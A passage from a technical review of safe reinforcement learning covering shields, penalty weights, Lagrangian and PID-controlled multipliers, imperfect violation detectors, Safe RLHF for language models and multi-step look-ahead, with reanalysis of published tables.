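A fixed penalty per violation is the only one of these that doesn't rely on a predicate, so it also covers dangers that the predicate misses. If the penalty is β and the 0.3 in the one-state example is accurate, the risky action earns an average of 10 − 0.7β. This is less than the cautious action's reward of 1 when β is above about 12.9. The agent has to commit violations to learn this, which rules the method out for many physical systems. The agent may also learn slowly if violations are rare.

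The loss can penalise each action that a shield blocks, instead of each accident. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove when this penalty is enough to make an optimal policy avoid interventions altogether. Their shield hands control to a backup policy when a proposed action is riskier than the backup's choice by more than a threshold. The backup then guides the agent to safety, but in the training data the episode ends at the intervention with a negative reward, such as −1.

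They show that every optimal policy for this modified problem triggers no interventions, provided that the shield never blocks all the actions in a state. Any negative penalty is enough, however small, because ordinary rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always picks an allowed action therefore earns at least 0 from any point onwards, while an agent that triggers the shield earns a negative reward and then nothing.

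The proof fails if some states have no allowed action. An agent could collect rewards for many steps on the way to such a state, and those rewards could outweigh the penalty at the end. Wagener and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action's estimated risk with the backup's. The action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup, so it is always allowed. A shield that blocks every action above a fixed risk could block all the actions in a state, and so could a learned predicate that raises false alarms.

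The result also concerns optimal policies, which training rarely finds. For a policy whose return in the modified problem is ε below the best possible, Wagener and colleagues show that removing the shield raises the probability of failure by at most ε divided by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, a policy that falls short by 0.05 is therefore at most 0.05 more likely to fail without the shield. Larger penalties tighten this bound, but they loosen the corresponding bound on lost reward if the best policy would sometimes trigger the shield. The snake agents lost 100 for each blocked action but still did worse without their shield, perhaps partly because they had not reached an optimum and their games continued after an intervention.

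Wagener and colleagues found that the condition mattered in an experiment with the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One shield, which predicted the height just after the proposed action, prevented every violation in training. Policies trained with this shield were consistently unsafe when it was removed, probably because it had sometimes blocked every available action. Policies trained with a shield that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

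The penalty for a correction depends on how far the shield had to move the action. With a torque limit of 10, a penalty equal to the squared correction is 4 for a proposed torque of 12 and 25 for one of 15. This restores the difference in training signal that a projection shield removes when it replaces both proposals with 10.

*Safety Filtering While Training* tested this penalty on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the course, so perfect tracking would violate them. The maximum return was 250. Some agents trained without a filter and received a fixed penalty for each violation. Others trained with a filter, were penalised for corrections, and started each episode in a state from which the filter could keep them safe.

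| Training method | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per violation, no filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Cost per violation, no filter | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| Cost per violation, no filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Cost per violation, no filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Cost of correction, with filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
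| Cost of correction, with filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Cost of correction, with filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Cost of correction, with filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The low rate of training violations came mainly from the filter, since the rate barely changed with the penalty weight. The weight mattered much more when the filter was off. Agents trained with a weight of 0.1 or 1 depended on the filter so heavily that they could hardly fly without it, while those trained with a weight of 10 or 100 kept the same average return. All the agents still violated the constraints without the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations.

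The same study trained policies in a more realistic simulator and then tested them on a real quadrotor. When policies trained with the filter, the share of training steps in violation fell from 11.9% to 6.3% and 2.7% as the weight on corrections rose from 0.1 to 1 and 10. Without the filter, it was 47.7% with no penalty and 14.3% with a penalty of 1 per violation. All the real flights used the filter. In these flights, the best policy trained with the filter had a return of 316.1 out of 375, compared with 311.7 for the policy trained with a penalty of 1 per violation. Training with the filter therefore improved safety during training much more than it improved final performance.

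For discrete actions, a designer can get a similar penalty by applying the safety loss to the base policy instead of the shielded one. With a hard shield, −log P_π(safe|s) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from the shielded policy π+ to the base policy π. If the shield forbids actions that hold half of the base policy's probability, the loss is 0.69. This loss doesn't vanish under a correct hard shield, so it keeps training the network not to propose forbidden actions.

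### Testing each part of PLPG separately

Yang and colleagues claim that both parts of PLPG are essential. They tested this by training agents with only the shielded gradient, only the safety loss, or both. The loss-only agent had the highest return in one task, so it must also have learned from reward. It was presumably an unshielded agent with the safety loss added to its ordinary policy gradient. The description of the experiment swaps the equation numbers of the two gradients, even in the published version, but the labels in the results table are consistent with the other results.

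Each cell below gives the return followed by total violations during training, both scaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over five runs.

| Configuration | Shielded gradient, perfect sensors | Loss, perfect sensors | Both, perfect sensors | Shielded gradient, noisy sensors | Loss, noisy sensors | Both, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.01 |
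| Stars, slips | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| Pacman, one fire | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Pacman, two fires | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.39 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother | 0.91 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.14 | 0.62 / 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
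| Car Racing, curlier | 0.76 / 0.32 | 0.67 / 0.20 | 0.65 / 0.17 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.33 |

The best evidence for combining the loss with the shielded gradient comes from Stars with reliable moves and noisy sensors. Adding the loss there reduced violations from 0.29 to 0.01, but also reduced return from 0.95 to 0.74. With the loss alone, violations were 0.47. We would expect this if the shield protects the agent early on, before the loss has had much effect, and the loss then keeps the network from cancelling the shield.

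The loss did not help in noisy Pacman. With one fire, it lowered the return from 0.84 to 0.71 and left violations essentially unchanged. The missing credit term may be part of the reason. The Pacman rules look two steps ahead and assume that a fire can move to any neighbouring cell at each step. Under this assumption, a fire next to the agent can reach every cell the agent could move to, so the rules rate all five actions as about equally unsafe. The loss is then large, but its gradient is close to zero. The agent would have to learn not to get so close to the fire, but the direct term doesn't train it to do that in that state.

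On the smoother Car Racing track with perfect sensors, the loss alone achieved a higher return than the combination (1.00 compared with 0.62) and fewer violations (0.14 compared with 0.21). Yang and colleagues attribute the success of the loss in Car Racing to the car's inertia.

The Car Racing results have a bigger problem. With perfect sensors, the soft shield acts as a hard one and the safety loss is zero, so adding the loss to the shielded gradient should not change the algorithm. Yet violations were 0.58 with the shielded gradient alone and 0.21 with the loss added on the smoother track, and 0.32 and 0.17 on the curlier one.

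Chance could explain the gap of 0.37 between identical algorithms, but if five runs per method can produce a gap that large, most of the other differences in the table are too small to be good evidence. Another possible explanation is that the code applies the loss to the base policy, where it would not be zero. This could teach the car to avoid grass even in situations that the rules don't cover, because the network shares weights. In that case, the experiment tested a somewhat different loss from the one in the paper.

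On the smoother track with perfect sensors, PLPG had 0.21 violations and the rejection shield had 0.84. The agent with only the shielded gradient still had 0.58, even though it already differentiates the right policy. Correcting the gradient mismatch therefore seems to explain less than half of the gap between PLPG and the rejection shield.

Yang and colleagues report that, with noisy sensors, the combination had 25.5% fewer violations than the loss alone and 15.5% fewer than the shielded gradient alone. Their table gives relative reductions of 41% and 34%, or differences of 22.3 and 16.5 points (hundredths on the 0-to-1 scale), so the reported percentages are again closer to point differences. The combination also benefited from the tuning of α. The candidate values included α = 0, which means no safety loss, and by Yang and colleagues' own rule it should have been selected in both noisy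 Pacman configurations, though only by a margin of 0.01.

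## Setting the weight of safety against reward

The useful range of the safety coefficient α depends on the size of the rewards and on the probabilities the predicate gives, so a value that works in one task may have no effect in another.

### The useful range of α

Let q be the probability that the shielded policy takes the risky action in the one-state example. The expected reward is 1 + 9q and the policy safety is 1 − 0.7q, so PLPG maximises

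$$F(q) = 1 + 9q + \alpha \log(1 - 0.7q)$$

Raising q slightly gains reward at a rate of 9 and lowers the safety term at a rate of 0.7α/(1 − 0.7q). These rates are equal when

$$q = \frac{10}{7} - \frac{\alpha}{9}$$

If α is below 3.86, the formula gives a value above 1, so the best policy always takes the risky action. If α is above 12.86, the value is negative and the best policy never takes it. In between, the best policy mixes the two actions. With α = 8, the best policy has q = 0.54 and a policy safety of 0.62. Training starts at q = 0.23, where policy safety is 0.84, so an agent with α = 8 becomes less safe as it trains. Training makes an agent safer only if α is above about 10.8.

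More generally, suppose the risky action earns Δ more than a completely safe one and the predicate assigns it a safety of p. The lower threshold is Δp/(1 − p) and the upper one is Δ/(1 − p). Both are proportional to Δ, so multiplying every reward by 10 raises them to 38.6 and 128.6. A designer who changes the units of the reward therefore has to change α as well.

Errors in the predicate also change the thresholds. If the predicate wrongly assigns the risky action a safety of 0.9, the thresholds become 81 and 90. Setting α = 13 would rule out the risky action if the predicate were correct, but with this error the agent would take it every time and come to harm 70% of the time. The predicate would still estimate the policy's safety at 0.9, so tuning α against its estimates would not reveal the problem.

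### What advantage normalisation does to the weight

PPO normally uses the advantage for Ψ, which is how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. Many implementations normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, σ. The stable-baselines library, which Yang and colleagues used, does this by default. If the program leaves the safety loss as it is, the update points in the same direction as

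$$\nabla_\theta J + \alpha\sigma\,\nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)$$

The effective weight is therefore ασ. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so the units of the reward no longer matter.

The drawback is that the weight changes during training. In the one-state example, σ is 9√(q(1 − q)), which is 3.8 at the start and 1.5 when q reaches 0.97. With exact gradients, any α below about 1.57 lets the policy move all the way to the risky action, while α = 5 holds q at 0.08. No value of α brings q to zero, because σ shrinks as the policy becomes more predictable, and dividing by a small σ magnifies what remains of the reward term.

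In a real task, a batch contains many states, so σ depends on how much returns vary across all of them. If the agent finds a large reward in one place, the weight on safety at a junction elsewhere may therefore change.

### The sweep over α in PLPG

Yang and colleagues trained agents with five values of α, using noisy sensors. The first table gives the return, scaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over five runs.

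| Configuration | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Stars, slips | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Pacman, one fire | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pacman, two fires | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Car Racing, smoother | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Car Racing, curlier | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
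| Mean | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The second gives total violations during training, scaled and averaged in the same way.

| Configuration | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Stars, slips | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Pacman, one fire | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pacman, two fires | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
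| Car Racing, smoother | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Car Racing, curlier | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The best weights were mostly between 0.1 and 1. On average, raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 gave nearly all of the benefit, reducing violations from 0.49 to 0.35 while barely changing the return. The same range worked in every task, which is surprising because the maximum return used for scaling varied from 10 to 900. Advantage normalisation may explain this, because it removes the effect of reward units.

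Of the five values of α, 5 gave the lowest return in all six configurations. In five of them, it also gave more violations than training with no safety loss. In Stars with reliable moves, violations rose from 0.01 at α = 1 to 0.50 at α = 5, or from roughly 150 crashes in 600,000 steps to 7,500.

A heavier weight on safety could cause more accidents by making the updates too large, since PPO's limit on policy changes may not cover the safety term. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, warn that a large weight on cost can destabilise learning in this way, and they divide the whole update by one plus the weight to prevent it. The published PLPG update does not include this division.

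Large updates could also make the base policy favor one action so strongly that the shield cannot correct it. Suppose moving up is safe in most states, and training raises its probability to 0.999 everywhere. If there is a fire above the agent and the predicate gives moving up a 0.01 chance of being safe, the shielded policy still moves up about 91% of the time, because the base policy gives the other actions almost no probability for the shield to scale up.

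A third possibility is that the agent never learns to find stars and walks into a fire to stop incurring the penalty for moving. This seems the least likely of the three, because a heavy safety loss should discourage it. Repeating the runs with the update divided by 1 + α would test the explanation based on update size, and recording how concentrated the base policy becomes would test the one based on lopsidedness.

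How Yang and colleagues chose α also affects how far to trust their main results. They chose the value with the fewest violations, and the noisy-sensor results in their main comparison match those from the sweep over α to two decimal places. They therefore seem to have used the same runs both to choose α and to measure performance. The lowest of several noisy averages is usually low partly by luck, so new runs would probably show somewhat more violations.

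Tuning α for each configuration also achieved little. The tuned values gave averages of 0.68 for return and 0.33 for violations, compared with 0.74 and 0.35 when α was 0.1 throughout. On the smoother track, choosing α = 1 instead of 0.1 reduced violations by 0.01 and return by 0.16. It would be better to choose α on one set of tracks and random seeds, subject to a minimum return, and report results on another set.

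### Letting a budget set the weight

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can choose how much harm to accept and let training find the weight. Lagrangian methods do this for a cost budget d by working with

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The policy trains to increase this quantity. After each batch, the program measures the cost Ĵ_c and adjusts the multiplier with a step size η:

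$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint, meaning the extra reward available per additional violation allowed. In the one-state example with a budget of 0.1 expected violations, the best policy takes the risky action one time in seven. Raising the budget by 0.01 would add about 0.13 reward, so λ is 12.86 per violation. The upper threshold for α has the same value because −log(1 − x) is close to x when the risk x is small, so α weights violations as λ does when the policy is nearly safe.

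A budget's main advantage is that it keeps its meaning when other things change. If every reward is ten times larger, the right λ is also ten times larger, but the agent still takes the risky action one time in seven. If the cost counts actual violations, a predicate that wrongly rates the risky action at 0.9 doesn't change that frequency either.

However, λ is slow to reach the right value and tends to overshoot it. Suppose λ starts at 0 in the example and η is 1. The cost is at most 0.7, so λ can rise by at most 0.6 per update. It takes at least 22 updates to reach 12.86, and the agent is over budget in all of them. The policy starts to take less risk only after that, and λ keeps rising until q falls below one in seven. By then λ is too high, so the agent becomes overcautious, λ falls and the cycle starts again. Even with very small steps, this example keeps cycling.

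Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in more than half of the environments they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They also point out that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume λ changes more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many policies that exceed the budget before it converges.

### PID control of the multiplier

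An ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated excess cost. Engineers call this integral control, and the usual remedy for its oscillations is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also reacts to the current error and to how fast it is changing. Stooke and colleagues apply the idea to λ:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current excess, Ĵ_c − d. I is the running total of the excess, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three constants K. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as the cost comes down, which damps the cycle. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the budget. The integral term is necessary because without it λ would drop to zero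 once the agent was exactly on budget.

In four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of values of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it made λ swing between extremes, and the return fell because the agent had less opportunity to learn from reward. In a task with a four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Stooke and colleagues tuned the constants by hand, so PID control replaces one number that is hard to choose with three whose exact values seem to matter less.

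These constants depend on the scale of the reward, just as α does. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, so that reward and cost always have equal influence when λ = 1. With this correction, learning curves were nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

Another problem arises if the budget is tight and the agent starts out unsafe, because the running total can grow so large that λ stays too high long after the agent has improved. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted average of recent excesses:

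$$I \leftarrow I + w\,(\Delta - I)$$

This prevents the build-up, but if the agent stays on budget, the average decays to zero and so does λ. The agent can therefore settle only where the excess is large enough to sustain the λ it needs. In the one-state example, where λ has to be 12.86, the excess would have to stay at 0.13 if K_P + K_I = 100, so the agent would violate more than twice as often as its budget of 0.1 allows. Capping the running total is safer, provided the cap is above the λ that the task requires.

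### Penalties that stop the agent learning the task

The thresholds for α describe the best policy at each weight, but an agent may never find that policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) reports an example among the baselines for its method of shielding multi-step moves. The agent crosses a simulated city by choosing moves that each take it to the next intersection. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and an episode ends if it enters a forbidden zone or a cell with a pedestrian.

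One baseline subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violated rule. It was run five times with each of six penalty sizes.

| Penalty | Return, large map | Violations, large map | Return, small map | Violations, small map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 139.9 | 0.716 | 112.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 144.4 | 0.693 | 110.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 146.9 | 0.681 | 110.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.000 | 139.4 | 0.704 | 104.3 |
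| 0.9 | 0.000 | 146.7 | 0.702 | 94.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 144.5 | 0.679 | 98.6 |

On the large map, the return was zero at every penalty tested, although the same agent without a penalty consistently solved the task. The goal was still worth reaching under the penalty, because a safe route existed and a successful agent's discounted return was about 0.6. Most early episodes probably ended in a violation and hardly any at the goal, so the agent learned that moving around led to penalties before it found the reward. Penalties below 0.1 might have worked, but Ascari and colleagues did not test any.

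These agents had relatively few violations, but only because they weren't doing the task. On the small map, where an agent had a 0.3 chance at each step of being forced to repeat its last action, the agents did learn the task, but a tenfold increase in the penalty reduced violations only from 112 to 99.

Ascari and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian baseline on the large map with four cost limits and four step sizes for λ. Each cell gives the return and the total violations, averaged over three runs.

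| Cost limit | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 / 817 | 0.405 / 638 | 0.203 / 370 | 0.000 / 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.608 / 828 | 0.602 / 773 | 0.094 / 339 | 0.000 / 211 |
| 0.15 | 0.609 / 864 | 0.408 / 593 | 0.101 / 329 | 0.000 / 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.610 / 835 | 0.606 / 832 | 0.402 / 481 | 0.164 / 350 |

The step size mattered much more than the limit. When the multiplier changed slowly, the agent had time to find the goal before violations were heavily penalized, but it committed over 800 of them. When the multiplier changed quickly, the agent usually failed to learn the task. A return of 0.405 is about what two successful runs and one failure would give, so many of the intermediate returns probably reflect how many runs succeeded. Designers should therefore exclude agents that don't do the task before comparing violations, as Ascari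 and colleagues did when they chose their Lagrangian settings.

### Choosing between a weight, a budget and a hard limit

A fixed weight makes sense when the harm has a known monetary cost. If a dropped parcel costs a warehouse €20 and each minute saved is worth €0.50, the penalty for a drop should equal the reward for saving 40 minutes. A penalty per violation represents this cost more directly than the safety loss, which matches it only when the risk is small.

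A budget is better when someone outside the project sets the acceptable rate of harm, or when nobody can say how much reward to give up to avoid a violation. Violations also have to be common enough to measure. If the limit is one violation per million steps, the agent has to complete about three million independent steps without a violation before the designer can be 95% confident of meeting it, and those steps provide almost no information for adjusting λ.

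Neither approach is suitable if a single violation is intolerable, because both allow violations as long as the average is acceptable. Such cases need a hard limit, which a shield or filter enforces at every step. One system can need both kinds of constraint. In a medical example from Kushwaha and colleagues, the drug dose must never exceed a maximum, and the risk of death must stay below a chosen probability.

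When costs vary by chance, a designer can also take a middle course by requiring the actual cost to stay below a threshold with high probability, rather than limiting only the expected cost as a standard budget does. *Safety by Design* (2026) studies this requirement for one-step decisions. If the noise has scale σ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, a standard bound keeps the chance of a breach below δ when the expected cost is at least σ√(2 ln(1/δ)) under the threshold. For δ = 0.05, this margin is about 2.4σ. In the paper's model, the chosen action affects both the noise and the average cost, so some actions need a wider margin than others.

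### When a faulty predicate measures the budget

A budget is only as good as the count of violations behind it. Suppose a detector catches 60% of violations and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of safe steps. If v is the true violation rate, the measured rate m is

$$m = 0.6\,v + 0.005\,(1 - v)$$

An agent that exactly meets a measured limit of 2% has a true rate of (0.02 − 0.005)/(0.6 − 0.005), or about 2.5%. False alarms partly offset the misses. Without false alarms, the true rate could be 3.3%.

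False alarms cause a different problem if they are more frequent than the limit allows. With a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, even a perfectly safe agent would appear to exceed a 2% limit. λ would then keep rising, and the agent would end up ignoring reward to avoid alarms.

To keep the true rate at or below 2%, the designer can set v = 0.02 in the formula, which gives a measured limit of 1.69%. But the detector's error rates are also estimates. If the 60% detection rate comes from 100 known violations and the 0.5% false-alarm rate from 10,000 known safe steps, the lower 95% confidence bounds are about 51% and 0.39%. Lower bounds are the cautious choice for both, because fewer false alarms mean that real violations make up more of the measured rate. The measured rate is also estimated from a sample, so its upper confidence bound should be within the limit.

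| What the designer allows for | Highest acceptable measured rate |
|---|---|
| No detector errors | 2% |
| Estimated error rates | 1.69% |
| Lower bounds on the error rates | 1.4% |
| Lower bounds, and sampling error over 10,000 steps | 1.2% |

Each of the three bounds can fail 5% of the time, so all three hold together with at least 85% probability. The calculation also treats steps as independent, but violations often come in clusters. When they do, the designer should count episodes instead of steps.

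Training can undo this margin by favouring violations that the detector misses. If the detector catches only 30% of the trained policy's violations, a measured violation rate of 2% corresponds to a true rate of 5.1%, and even a measured rate of 1.2% corresponds to 2.4%. The designer therefore has to measure the detector's sensitivity again on the new policy's violations.

### Safe RLHF

Language model training is a large-scale example of a learned cost with an adaptive weight. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its output serves as the reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a limit on harm to RLHF and used the resulting method to train Alpaca-7B, a small language model.

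In Safe RLHF, annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. A reward model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harm comparisons and safety labels. Comparisons only rank responses, so the labels are needed to set a zero point, with harmful responses above it and harmless ones below. Without the zero point, the method would reduce to trading off helpfulness against harm with a fixed weight.

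Dai and colleagues start from the requirement that every response should have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead. With C̄ as a moving average of the cost, the update is

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \eta\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d)$$

The logarithm keeps λ positive. The limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

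An average of this kind doesn't limit how often harm occurs. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero, so very harmless responses can offset a very harmful one. A designer who cares about the rate of harm should give each harmful response a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0.

After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of responses to a set of test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. The adaptive weight was only one cause of this drop. Each round also added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses.

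The comparison with fixed weights is more relevant to the choice of method. Dai and colleagues tested seven, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below put too much emphasis on helpfulness, and weights of 5 and above put too much on harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the adaptive method in GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ could do as well, so the adaptive method's advantage must come from how λ changed during training, gaps between the weights tested, or some other difference between the methods.

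The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. A classifier that is wrong about 15% of the time is too inaccurate to verify a 2.45% rate of harm, so it matters that people judged the final responses.

### Later work on uncertain costs

Several successors keep the learned cost model and change the constraint or the weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images and uses the same update for λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead. A fixed penalty can meet a budget if it applies only to the excess cost and is large enough. In the one-state example, if ρ × max(0, 0.7q − 0.1) is subtracted from the reward, the best policy takes the risky action one time in seven for any ρ above 12.86. A very large ρ may still stop the agent from learning, as in the city task.

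*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses sampling error. It splits the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate model and the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which is sensible when there are too few data to show that a model is safe. The split avoids the problem with the α sweep, which seems to have used the same runs for selection and evaluation.

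*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This could prevent harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost while the model generates a response, so a developer could adjust it without retraining.

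A confidence bound on the cost model's scores does not cover errors in the cost model itself. If the cost model consistently underrates one kind of harm, its scores on the held-out responses will have the same error, and collecting more responses will only bring the bound closer to a wrong estimate. To correct for this, people have to label a random sample of the trained model's responses, including ones that the cost model rated as harmless. The designer can then estimate how often the cost model misses harm or raises a false alarm, and tighten the budget as for any other faulty detector.

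## Covering dangers more than one step ahead

Even a very large weight on safety doesn't help if the predicate rates every action as safe until an accident is unavoidable. This can happen when the predicate looks only one step ahead and actions have delayed effects, as with a car that needs several seconds to stop.

Suppose a car stands 20 metres from a wall. Each second it accelerates, coasts or brakes, which changes its speed by +1, 0 or −1 metres per second, then travels at the new speed for that second. It crashes if it reaches the wall. A one-step predicate allows any action that keeps the car off the wall for the next second.

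| Second | Action | New speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | One-step check | Can the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerate | 1 | 19 | Pass | Yes |
| 2 | Accelerate | 2 | 17 | Pass | Yes |
| 3 | Accelerate | 3 | 14 | Pass | Yes |
| 4 | Accelerate | 4 | 10 | Pass | Yes |
| 5 | Accelerate | 5 | 5 | Pass | No |
| 6 | Brake | 4 | 1 | Pass | No |
| 7 | Brake | 3 | Crash | Fail | No |

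A car that brakes continuously from speed v covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 metres, which is 6 metres at 4 m/s and 10 metres at 5 m/s, so the fifth acceleration makes the crash certain. The check first fails two seconds later, when all three actions lead into the wall, leaving the shield no safe action. The safety loss is zero until then, and it lacks the credit term for earlier actions, so it would not discourage the fifth acceleration either.

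A two-step check would still pass that acceleration, because braking in the sixth second keeps the car off the wall, but a three-step check would reject it. In general, a check on an action that takes the car to speed v may have to cover v steps.

A designer who knows how the brakes work can write v(v−1)/2 < distance into the predicate. Checking that condition after one step is enough, so the system doesn't have to look further ahead. For more complicated systems, a program can do the equivalent calculation from a model, as Pranger and Könighofer's tool does over 15 steps in one example, but someone has to build the model by hand. The four remedies below require less knowledge or a different kind.

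| Remedy | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Logical look-ahead | Rules for how the agent and the hazards move, and sensors for every place they could reach | Correct risks up to the horizon if the rules and readings are right, and nothing beyond it |
| Learned safety critic | Experience of unsafe outcomes, or a correct one-step predicate | Nothing, if the critic is a neural network |
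| Risk budget | A cost signal and a learned critic | An average cost within the budget, plus a margin that grows with the critic's largest error |
| Robust shield | A correct safety formula, a finite set of safety-relevant states and samples of every action | A limit on the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence |

### Writing more steps into the rules

Yang and colleagues tested logical look-ahead in Pacman by extending the ProbLog program to cover several moves. A program that looks N steps ahead needs a sensor for every cell within N moves of the agent. ProbLog compiles the program once into a circuit, a fixed sequence of sums and products, then evaluates it to get safety probabilities.

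| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation (s) | Evaluation (s) | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – | – |

Looking further ahead improved both safety and return, and most of the benefit came from the second step. The two-step results match those of PLPG in the main experiment with one fire and perfect sensors, so this test probably used the same configuration. Unshielded PPO had 0.92 violations in that experiment, so even three steps of look-ahead prevented less than 40% of an unshielded agent's violations.

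The computation required grows much faster than the benefit. Looking a fourth step ahead made the circuit 45 times larger, and a car travelling at 10 m/s would need to look ten steps ahead. If 27.39 seconds is the evaluation time for a single state, evaluating the circuit at each of 600,000 training steps would take 190 days, which may be why there are no results for four-step lookahead.

The program also has to describe how the agent and the fires move. Ascari and colleagues object that this requires a model of the environment, a requirement that probabilistic logic shields were supposed to remove.

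### Learning the risk from experience

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation later on. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one from a signal I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\;\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

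where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. After each batch of experience, training moves the left side towards the right side by reducing the squared difference between them. Information about a failure therefore spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it.

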